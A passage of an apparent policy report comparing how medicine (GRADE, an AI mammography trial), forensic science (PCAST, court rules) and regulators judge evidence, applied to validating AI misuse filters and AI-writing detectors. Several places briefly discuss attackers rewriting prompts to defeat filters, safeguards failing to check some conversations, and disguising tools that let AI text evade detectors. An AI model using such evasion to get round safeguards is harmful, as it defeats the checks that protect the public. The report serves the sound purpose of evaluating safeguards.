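Its main outcome, which the researchers fixed in advance, was the rate of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. This outcome also helps with the last QUADAS-2 question, because it allows time for cancers that screening missed to become apparent. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the rest from Gommers and colleagues.

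| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers with less work and no more false alarms is impressive, but the interim figures in *Augmentation or erosion?* suggest that about three-quarters of recalled women still did not have cancer.

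The evidence that women were better off is weaker. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) described this as "a 12% reduction", which is the best estimate but could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and they succeeded. Under GRADE, imprecision would not lower the certainty of that claim, because the whole interval is below a 20% increase, but it would lower the certainty of the claim that AI support prevents interval cancers.

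The rise in sensitivity also seems more reassuring than it should. Screening researchers normally calculate sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, and the figures in the table fit this formula. Sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% if AI had found the extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, so most of the improvement reflects the extra cancers found at screening.

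AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, so finding them sooner may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real, because most of the extra tumours were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small tumours that haven't spread would never have become dangerous.

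Interval cancers are themselves a surrogate for deaths, though a fairly good one. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that they tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even the 12% reduction at the usual level of significance.

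### Which questions about safeguards researchers can randomise

Randomised trials of AI are becoming more common. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and measure how this affects what they do. Such trials suit questions about safeguards whose answers depend on human behaviour.

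For example, researchers could collect essays whose authorship they know, give them to teachers, show a random half of the teachers a detector's scores, and count the wrong accusations in each group. A company could randomly assign accounts to an old or a new filter and compare how many legitimate users abandon their work. Researchers could also give novices a filtered model, an unfiltered model or only a search engine, and ask them to attempt a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. Comparing the three groups would show how much the unfiltered model helps and how much of that help the filter removes.

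Finding out whether a filter flags a given set of requests doesn't require randomisation, because testers can send the same requests through both versions.

Randomised trials are least useful for the questions that worry governments most. Real criminals won't enrol in a trial. A company with many millions of users could in principle measure a filter's effect on rare misuse, but it would have to leave some users without the filter, which would be indefensible if the misuse could kill thousands. Ways of bypassing the filter can also spread from one group to the other, which spoils the comparison.

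The guidelines warn that people in the control group may use another AI system without permission, participants may influence each other, and the company may update the model during the study. Researchers can reduce these problems by assigning whole classes or teams rather than individuals, checking which AI systems participants use, and keeping the model version fixed.

The guidelines also set a stricter standard of proof for new causal claims. A result should be one that chance would produce less than 0.5% of the time if there were no real effect, rather than the usual 5%. The mammography trial's difference in sensitivity would not meet this standard, because chance would produce a difference that large 3.1% of the time.

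### Objections to GRADE

One criticism is that two careful reviewers may rate the same study differently. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge low agreement between people using RoB 2, a leading tool for judging bias in trials. Reviewers also choose different cut-offs. One team labelled a study as at high risk of bias if it had one serious flaw, another required two, and a third required three. Guyatt and colleagues think three is hard to justify, but concede that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to a wrong result. In response, they offer simpler tools and ask reviewers to state and justify their cut-off. This won't make reviewers agree, but it lets readers see where they differ. Most AI companies don't disclose this much when they summarise their own tests.

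*Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that other critics question whether observational evidence should start with a lower rating than trials. GRADE's defenders can point out that the rating can be raised. They also accept that some treatments need no trial, such as insulin for a diabetic emergency that was previously almost always fatal. But a high-quality observational study that finds a modest effect will usually remain at low certainty. That seems reasonable when a trial was possible and nobody ran it. It is less fair to a field where trials are often impossible. A regulator who copied the rule would rate nearly all evidence about real AI misuse as low and learn little from the ratings.

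When trials are scarce, GRADE allows reviewers to use indirect evidence if they say so and rate it lower. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, for example, guideline panels used studies of patients with severe lung failure from other causes. Guyatt and colleagues argue that even very uncertain evidence is better than none, but they cite the misplaced enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine as a warning. Brozek and colleagues extend the method to mathematical models and ask reviewers to rate both the model and its input data. They recommend describing the ideal model first, so that the available data don't dictate its design. The same approach would help when a developer uses the time testers took to break a safeguard to estimate how much misuse it prevents.

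*Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter to the *BMJ*, makes the harsher complaint that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. A formal rating can make a weak body of research look more respectable. The best protection is probably to publish each rating with the reasons for it.

### What carries over to AI

Regulators could adopt much of GRADE as it stands. They can fix the question and the outcomes before looking at the evidence, rate the evidence for each outcome separately, and keep their judgment of its certainty separate from the decision. They can also treat indirectness as a reason to doubt a study that has no other faults.

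GRADE users seldom lower certainty because the patients in a trial were older or sicker than the patients they have in mind. Experience supports this, since a drug that cuts a risk by a third in one group usually does about the same in others. But an AI safeguard that stops nearly every plain request may fail against a determined adversary. A regulator should therefore assume that results for one kind of attacker do not apply to another until someone shows that they do.

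The assumption that the target doesn't adapt also fails for AI safeguards. Tumours don't change shape in response to radiologists finding earlier ones. Viruses do evolve to escape treatments, which is why the antibody case is so useful, but omicron took many months to appear, while an attacker can rewrite a prompt in seconds. Averaging results across studies also makes less sense when attackers can choose the weakest point.

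Trials also take longer than most AI models last. The Swedish researchers enrolled their first participant in April 2021 and published the results on interval cancers in January 2026. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology filter after about two months. Medicine has a milder version of this problem with devices such as glucose monitors, which improve faster than researchers can test them. Guideline panels have either excluded studies of obsolete devices or kept them but rated their evidence as less certain.

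Keeping the old studies seems better for AI safeguards, because excluding them would often leave no evidence. But an old test should count for a new version only if someone has checked what changed. The antibody panel checked with laboratory tests, which were quick and could show that the drugs had probably stopped working. For a new version of a filter, testers could rerun the old attacks and give skilled attackers a few days to try to break it.

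## How forensic science decides whether a method is valid

Forensic examiners compare items from a crime scene, such as fingerprints, bullets or hairs, with samples from a suspect and tell the court whether they match. For most of the twentieth century, US courts accepted this testimony because the examiners were experienced and agreed with one another that their methods worked. Hardly anyone had measured how often examiners were wrong. The Department of Justice once called fingerprint analysis infallible, according to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST).

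DNA analysis exposed the problem with older forensic methods, although it had early problems of its own. People hailed it as infallible in the late 1980s, but laboratories had no validated rule for deciding whether two DNA patterns matched, and in 1989 a New York court refused to admit it. Scientists then made DNA analysis reliable enough to check the older methods. By 2016, DNA tests had cleared 342 convicted people. In many of these cases, an examiner had wrongly told the jury that hair, bullets, bite marks or similar evidence strongly implicated the defendant.

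Hair comparison did especially poorly. In 2002, FBI scientists ran DNA tests on hairs that the bureau's examiners had found indistinguishable under a microscope. In 9 of 80 cases (11%), the hairs came from different people. This share of wrong matches depends on how many of the suspects were guilty as well as on the examiners' skill. The first results of a later review showed that FBI hair examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the trials where their evidence counted against the defendant.

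### What a judge has to decide

From 1923, many American courts admitted a scientific method if experts in its field generally accepted it. This test is weak when the field consists of people who practise the method for a living, as fingerprint examiners do, because they can be expected to accept it.

The Supreme Court gave federal judges a broader test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug had caused birth defects. Judges should consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether researchers have published it after peer review, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use, and whether experts generally accept it. These factors are a guide, so a method can fail one and still be admissible. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the court held that judges must also screen testimony from experts who rely on experience instead of science.

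Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the main requirements for expert testimony. The testimony must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the expert must have applied those methods reliably to the case. Many judges had left these questions to the jury, treating unreliability as a reason to give testimony less weight rather than to exclude it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives this as the reason the rule needed amending in 2023. The amended rule explicitly requires the side offering the expert to first convince the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements.

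A judge can apply the rule properly only if somebody has measured the method's reliability. In 2009 the National Research Council reported that nobody had done this for much forensic evidence. Examiners of bite marks, bullets and other patterns mostly lacked studies of their error rates and of how common the features they relied on were. Without knowing how common a feature is, a jury can't tell how much weight to give a match. The council blamed the whole system, including its fragmented laboratories, uneven training and lack of research, rather than a few bad examiners.

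### Foundational validity and validity as applied

In 2015, President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what else scientists could do to strengthen forensic science. PCAST set out what evidence a method needs to be considered valid, then checked which methods had it.

PCAST distinguishes foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies show that it is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, with measured error rates low enough for the intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner in the case was capable of using it reliably and did so. Both are necessary, so an examiner's care cannot make up for a method's lack of foundational validity.

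The way to establish a method's foundational validity depends on how much of the method is written down. In ordinary DNA analysis, the laboratory follows precise steps, and scientists can measure the reliability of each one. A fingerprint examiner decides which features matter and how much similarity is enough, and nobody can inspect that decision directly. PCAST therefore treats the examiner as a black box. In a black-box study, researchers who know which pairs of samples match give many independent pairs to many examiners and count the wrong answers.

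The study also has to meet several conditions:

- The samples resemble those in real cases. Clean, complete fingerprints tell us little about errors on smudged ones.
- Neither the examiners nor anyone in contact with them knows the right answers.
- The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance.
- People with no stake in the result run or oversee the study.
- Other scientists can obtain the data and any software.
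- Several separate groups reach similar results.

Records of real cases can't replace such a study, because the true answer is usually unknown. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, based on the bureau's 11 million identifications over 11 years and one known mistake. He had counted every undiscovered error as a success. Examiners also can't learn much from their mistakes in casework, because they rarely find out about them.

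To check validity as applied, PCAST wants each examiner to take regular proficiency tests on realistic samples, ideally mixed into ordinary work so that the examiner can't recognise them. The tests in use were often easy, and the president of the leading American testing company said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community".

The examiner should also keep notes that others can review, and should not know irrelevant facts about the case. FBI research found that fingerprint examiners often changed the features they had marked on a crime-scene print after seeing the suspect's print. An international committee blamed this kind of confirmation bias for the FBI's mistaken identification of a man after the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

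### Why the upper bound matters

PCAST wants juries to hear the upper 95% confidence bound on a method's error rate. When a study finds no errors, the rule of three approximates this bound. If a method makes no errors in ten independent tests, the exact bound is still 26%.

The same reasoning works when a study finds some errors. In a black-box study by the FBI, 169 fingerprint examiners judged pairs drawn from a set of 744. They wrongly declared a match 6 times in about 3,600 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, or 1 in 604. If the true rate were 1 in 306, a study of that size would produce about 12 false matches on average, and 6 or fewer only about 5% of the time. PCAST therefore gives 1 in 306 as the upper bound on the false-match rate.

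Reporting the upper bound on a method's error rate favours the defendant, which seems right when a false match could send someone to prison. It also gives laboratories a reason to run larger studies, since more data lowers the bound even if the estimated error rate stays the same.

### Verdicts on DNA, fingerprints, firearms and bite marks

PCAST found DNA analysis valid for samples from one person and for simple mixtures from two. Two people's profiles are extremely unlikely to match by chance, so most wrong results will come from mistakes such as swapping or contaminating samples, which may be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches. A lawyer who quotes only the chance of a coincidental match therefore omits the larger risk.

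Complex DNA mixtures, such as traces from several people who touched the same surface, are much harder to interpret. PCAST rejected examiners' subjective readings of them. Computer programs did better, but researchers had established their validity only for mixtures of up to three people in which the suspect supplied at least a fifth of the DNA.

In a New York State murder case that fell outside that range, two competing programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, gave conflicting results on whether the defendant's DNA was present in a sample at a trace level of about 1%. The judge excluded the evidence for lack of validation, and the defendant was later acquitted. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, told PCAST that empirical testing was unnecessary because his program's mathematics could not wrongly implicate anyone. PCAST (2017) disagreed because the mathematics relies on assumptions about DNA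 profiles that only tests can check.

For fingerprints and firearms, PCAST relied on three black-box studies:

| Study | Estimated false-positive rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, another crime laboratory | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

PCAST judged fingerprint analysis foundationally valid but warned that jurors would probably expect far fewer errors than it produces. Firearms analysis, where examiners match marks on ammunition to a particular gun, did not meet the same standard. PCAST approved of the design of one firearms study, the Ames study, which the Defense Department had commissioned and an independent laboratory had run. But it was the only study of its kind, and no scientific journal had published it.

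Earlier firearms studies had reported far fewer errors, mostly because of their design. In a closed-set study, the gun that fired each bullet is always among the options. Examiners can succeed by picking the closest match or by elimination, even if they cannot recognise when the right gun is absent. In casework, the right gun is often absent and the suspect is innocent. PCAST found that this design had understated false positives and inconclusive answers by more than a hundredfold. A test of an AI-text detector would have a similar flaw if a machine had written exactly one essay in each pair, because the detector would only have to choose the more suspicious essay.

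Bite-mark analysis did worst. There was no appropriate black-box study, and false-positive rates in the existing studies were typically above 10%, even though some used closed sets. Examiners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite. PCAST thought the method was unlikely ever to become valid and advised against spending much on trying to validate it. PCAST also found no adequate studies showing that examiners could trace a shoeprint to one particular shoe.

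### What prosecutors and examiners objected to

The FBI (2016) complained that PCAST had invented its own criteria, had not shown that scientists accept them, and had applied them inconsistently. The bureau also asked how many studies were enough. PCAST had required more than one in its report, and specified at least two in its January 2017 addendum.

PCAST is less definite about error limits. An appendix to its 2016 report says a reliable method's false-positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps considerably lower depending on the intended use. In one study, the upper bound on the false-positive rate for fingerprint analysis was 1 in 18, compared with 1 in 46 for firearms analysis. Fingerprint analysis still passed and firearms analysis failed, because fingerprint analysis had been tested in a second study. Requiring replication is defensible, but a reader could easily mistake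 the verdicts for a ranking by accuracy.

The Department of Justice announced that it would not follow the recommendations, and later published a longer rebuttal. The department argues that comparing patterns is not metrology, the science of measurement, so PCAST had no basis for applying that science's standards. The international vocabulary of metrology excludes properties without a magnitude, and examiners compare features by eye and report their conclusions in words. The department may well be right about the definition, but that doesn't show the methods are valid. Aَclaim such as "these bullets came from this gun" is either true or false, so researchers can still count how often examiners get it wrong.

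The department's legal argument is stronger. Under *Kumho Tire* and the official notes to Rule 702, experience alone can sometimes qualify an expert to testify. A court can therefore lawfully admit testimony that would fail PCAST's test. But one cannot infer from the testimony's admissibility how often the expert is wrong.

Many forensic organisations also argued that training, certification and long experience could establish a method's validity. In its addendum, PCAST accepted that these help examiners to practise a valid method well, but insisted that only testing can show that a method is valid. None of the organisations had suggested another way to show validity. One group of fingerprint specialists compared examiners to doctors, who often rely on judgement to treat patients when they lack firm evidence. PCAST replied that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's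 benefit, neither of which is true of a prosecution witness.

The same specialists worried that requiring black-box studies would use up money needed to make their methods more objective. PCAST partly agreed. It said that once such studies have established a method's error rate, more of them are worth less than research into replacing human judgement. It added that a field with no black-box studies could stop testifying and develop an objective method instead.

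The charge that PCAST had ignored relevant research was the easiest to check. On the day the report came out, the Justice Department said PCAST had left out "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet its criteria. PCAST asked for them. Twenty-six organisations and individuals responded, citing more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. None was an adequate black-box study that would have changed a verdict. In late December, the department told PCAST that it had no further studies.

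The most useful response came from Stephen Bunch, a firearms researcher who defended a 2003 study he co-wrote. The study used sets of samples, which can give examiners hints, but he thought a careful analysis could still learn something from it. The study had only eight examiners, and he calculated an upper bound of 4.3% on the error rate, about twice the Ames figure. A critic who recalculates the error rate is much more helpful than one who only asserts that the evidence exists.

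### How to count "inconclusive"

Examiners can also call a comparison inconclusive, and scientists disagree about how to count these results when calculating error rates. In an extreme example from PCAST, examiners make 1,000 comparisons and reach 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches. The false-positive rate is 1% of all comparisons but 100% of the conclusive ones. PCAST recommends counting only conclusive results because evidence against a defendant usually comes from one.

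The choice makes a large difference in real studies too. In the Ames study, 218 examiners gave 2,178 answers about cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly ruled out the gun 1,421 times, wrongly declared a match 22 times and answered "inconclusive" 735 times.

| Treatment of the 735 inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
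| Leave them out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

People who consider inconclusive answers acceptable point out that nobody is convicted on the basis of one, and that some samples really don't contain enough detail to decide. They also argue that counting these answers as errors would push examiners to guess. Critics answer that examiners who know they are being tested can protect their scores by calling difficult samples inconclusive. If they do so less often in casework, the study will understate their errors there. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer is a mistake when the sample contains enough information to decide.

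The Ames examiners were also about 33 times as likely to answer "inconclusive" when the guns were different as when the gun was the same (34% against 1%). In that study, an "inconclusive" answer was therefore strong evidence that the suspect's gun had not fired the cartridge. Some of the difference may arise because some laboratories don't let examiners rule out a gun whose general features are consistent with the cartridge. Because "inconclusive" sounds neutral, a jury will probably not realise that it favours the defendant.

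No single rate is enough to judge a method, because the three rates measure different things. Even PCAST's extreme example would mislead nobody if the report also gave the sensitivity as 0%, because readers would then see that every match was false. The safest course is to publish all the counts, separately for samples that truly match and samples that don't.

The same problem arises with AI detectors that can answer "unclear". A vendor could cut its reported error rate by having the detector answer "unclear" more often, until only the easiest texts got a verdict. A regulator should ask how many texts got no verdict and what schools or courts are supposed to do with them.

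### What courts did next

Some judges used PCAST's findings to limit what examiners may say, though courts did not adopt the findings wholesale. The Department of Justice lists ten rulings from 2016 to 2020 that cited the report in support of restricting firearms evidence, and gives them as a reason for publishing its rebuttal. In one of them, *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a judge in Washington, DC, let the examiner say only that the gun could not be excluded as the source. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled four to three that an examiner should not have testified without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun.

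This compromise removes the false certainty, but jurors who hear "cannot be excluded" still don't know how often such statements are wrong. According to Judicature's *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, scientific tests do not give a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that US courts have admitted.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers experts who use AI to reach their conclusions, but it does not clearly cover AI output presented to a jury without an expert. For example, a police officer might run a face-recognition search and report the result without knowing how the system works or how often it fails.

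The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to the machine's output. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some lawyers commented that there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said prosecutors were already using such evidence. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

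In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules narrowed the draft to AI. The revision would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether the system was validated in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude those results unless an expert can describe its training and show that the system is rarely wrong.

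The committee did not put this version out for comment. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group of companies and defence lawyers, the committee wanted technical experts to examine it first and scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the courts need the rule at all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

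Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, would use the hearsay rules instead, as Solum reports in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, but no rule squarely stops a witness from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin would treat AI statements like an absent person's, with exceptions for those that deserve admission. The committee had doubted that hearsay rules would fit, because their remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with a machine. Bellin's approach might be quicker to adopt, but a judge would still need error rates to know whether the machine's statement was reliable.

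### Applying these standards to AI safeguards

For validation, an AI filter is closer to a fingerprint examiner than to a DNA laboratory, because nobody can write down the steps by which a large neural network classifies a request as harmful, or check them one at a time. Regulators should therefore expect black-box studies of the filter, even though it might seem to meet PCAST's definition of an objective method, which includes any procedure precise enough for an automated system to carry out.

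Policymakers should also expect these studies before they rely on the safeguard. A company that says it has served millions of users and knows of only one serious failure is making the same argument as the FBI fingerprint chief. Certificates, codes of practice and agreement among AI engineers are no better as proof, since bite-mark examiners also had professional societies, and those did not show that their method was valid.

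The distinction between the two kinds of validity may be the most useful idea for regulators to borrow. Anthropic's bioweapon filters never checked some contractor conversations, which was a failure of validity as applied. For each deployment, someone has to check that the safeguard is switched on, that its version and threshold match those in the study, and that the users and languages are similar to those studied. Someone also has to check the staff who act on its output. A teacher who sees a detector's score before reading an essay may find signs of AI writing for the same reason that fingerprint examiners found extra matching features.

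PCAST also allows weaker methods in an investigation than in a prosecution, because a poor lead does less harm than a wrongful conviction. A regulator could similarly allow a detector with modest evidence to be used to select essays for a friendly conversation, but forbid its use as proof of cheating.

Some of the courtroom's approach would work badly for AI. A judge has to admit or exclude a piece of evidence, although in the firearms rulings judges have looked for something in between. Regulators can approve a safeguard for some uses, require monitoring, and withdraw approval later, so they can make better use of graded ratings like those in medicine.

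Excluding unproven evidence also has different effects in court than in AI regulation. If a judge keeps out a bite-mark expert, the jury decides on the remaining evidence, and criminal courts already accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. Users may have less protection if a regulator bans an unproven filter but the model stays on the market. A filter that costs little to run and rarely blocks harmless requests may be worth keeping without proof that it works, as long as nobody treats it as a reason to relax other precautions.

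PCAST could ask for several studies by separate groups because fingerprints stay the same while the researchers work. Filters and attackers change during that time, so regulators could require several groups to study the general method and ask only for a shorter test of each new version.

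## Policies that relied on overstated detection results

Unlike courts, where a judge can exclude a method that nobody has validated, universities and legislatures can act on one immediately. Several have made decisions that depend on software to distinguish AI writing from human writing, abuse images from innocent ones, or 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds. Some of the error rates they relied on were wrong, and others were accurate but didn't measure what the decision depended on.

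### Turnitin's 1%

In April 2023 Turnitin added an AI writing detector to its software, which many universities already used to find copied passages. According to Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), customers had less than a day's notice and at first could not turn the detector off. Turnitin did warn teachers about the detector's mistakes, and Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* told them to use its results to start a conversation, "not to draw a conclusion".

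*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them over AI. The university calls these figures, which come from internal documents, "substantially overstated". It says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including every case that rested only on Turnitin's detector, but it won't say how many students it wrongly accused. Other documents that Bergin cites indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector alone. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs.

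Washington State University had a rule against using an AI detector as the only evidence against a student, but instructors brought such cases anyway. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, reports that a third of the university's hearing-board cases about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because a detector was the only evidence. Some of those students may have used AI, so this figure isn't a false-positive rate.

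These decisions relied on a false-positive rate of less than 1%. At the launch, Turnitin said it achieved this rate by flagging text only when it was 98% sure, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool*. The 98% is the company's threshold for flagging text, but a reader could easily mistake it for the detector's accuracy.

Turnitin produced the 1% figure in its own laboratory. Seven weeks later, Turnitin (2023) acknowledged that real use gave different results. It ran the detector on 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT and found that false positives were more common when the detector judged less than 20% of a paper to be AI-written. The company then limited its claim to papers that scored above 20%, put an asterisk on lower scores, and raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing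 detection tool* gives the false positive rate in the larger test as 0.7%.

That test was large, and the company disclosed an unfavorable result. But the company was testing its own product, and the numbers were hard to interpret. Turnitin also announced a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, meaning that 4 in every 100 highlighted sentences were human-written. That is a precision of 96%, not a false-positive rate, which Melbourne's page gives as 0.2% for sentences. A teacher who compared the two pages might wrongly conclude that the detector had become 20 times better.

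Turnitin said it had checked 38.5 million submissions by mid-May 2023 and flagged 9.6% of them as more than 20% AI-written. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written papers, up to about one in ten of those flags was a mistake.

### Workado's 98%

The clearest overstatement came from Workado, a much smaller company based in Arizona, which advertised that its detector could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI had written a text. It sold the detector mainly to marketers and other professional writers, for $49 a month.

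Workado had neither built the model nor tested it on its customers' kind of writing. According to the *Complaint* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, students in Norway made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% was their result on academic text. They also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written material. Workado advertised the 98.3% figure and told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia.

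In April 2025, the FTC misdescribed a test result when it announced its case against Workado for doing the same. It said independent testing had shown an accuracy of "just 53 percent" on general-purpose content, and one of its officials said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But the 53.2% in the complaint is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI text it caught, and its accuracy was up to 74.5%. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones, whereas a coin toss would flag half. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) repeated the 53% as an accuracy rate. The FTC's error doesn't excuse Workado, whose detector missed almost half of the AI text.

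The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025, the company can't make any claim about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests, studies or other expert evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must be good enough, extensive enough and recent enough to support the claim when considered with all other relevant evidence. It must do so every time the company repeats the claim, so Workado couldn't keep quoting an old test after new AI models had made it obsolete.

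The order also requires Workado to keep records, including the test data, the steps it took to keep training data out of the test, any evidence that contradicts its claims, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected uses. The last item requires Workado to justify what GRADE calls directness. A regulator could use this list for almost any safeguard.

However, the order sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require independent testing of the product. Two advocacy groups asked for such testing, but the FTC refused because it thought the existing terms were enough. Outsiders also may not see the company's evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although it still refers to such a provision by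 title. The order also binds only Workado. Crowell & Moring note that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing.

### Detectors that did much better

Workado's failure is weak evidence about other products. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three leading commercial detectors and an older open-source one. The test set combined human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and reviews, with matching texts by four AI models. The open-source detector flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages as AI, depending on the genre. The commercial detectors flagged at most 2.4% in any genre, and the best, Pangram, flagged less than 1% while missing at most 2% of the AI text.

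Three later tests also ran commercial detectors on human writing. The research group Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 established authors, all written before 2022. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) took 200 human texts from a public test set. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 academic abstracts published between 2013 and 2015.

| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
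|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, range across genres | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | not tested |
| Karr and colleagues | 0 of 306 | 0 of 306 | not tested |

These results show that detectors can work, but they don't vindicate the universities. None of the four tests included Turnitin or student essays. Jabarian and Imas also set each detector's threshold separately for each genre, using the same passages they then tested it on. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, on a scale from 0 to 1. A school wouldn't know the best threshold for its own students' essays. But Jabarian and Imas also ran tests with thresholds they had fixed independently, and they report that Pangram still made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages.

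The best evidence about applicants' own writing comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026). They ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admission cycles before ChatGPT could have affected them, and they found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. They counted only high-confidence flags, so a university that acted on weaker ones might wrongly accuse more people.

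Isley and colleagues also tested how well people do without a detector. Admissions officers rated essays for signs of AI, and in a random pair of one AI and one human essay, they would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time. The study relied on GPTZero's verdicts to determine which essays were AI-written. If a university switches off its detector, teachers will still suspect some students of using AI, and they may be wrong more often than a good detector would be.

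Human writing that an AI has edited is one of two kinds of text that remain difficult for detectors. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of genuine abstracts, and the two detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results. They describe this as a stand-in for the help that university rules permit, but their prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar and which some universities would forbid. The experiment does show that a teacher can't tell from a score whether the ideas were the student's.

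The other is AI text from people trying to avoid detection. When Epoch AI gave models five samples of an author's work to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the output, compared with at most 1% with a simple prompt. Tests of software that disguises AI writing gave conflicting results. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram withstood one such tool, StealthGPT. When Karr and colleagues used another, Undetectable AI, more than 96% of the AI text got past both detectors. So a detector with very few false positives may still miss most of the students who set out to cheat.

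### Why universities withdrew

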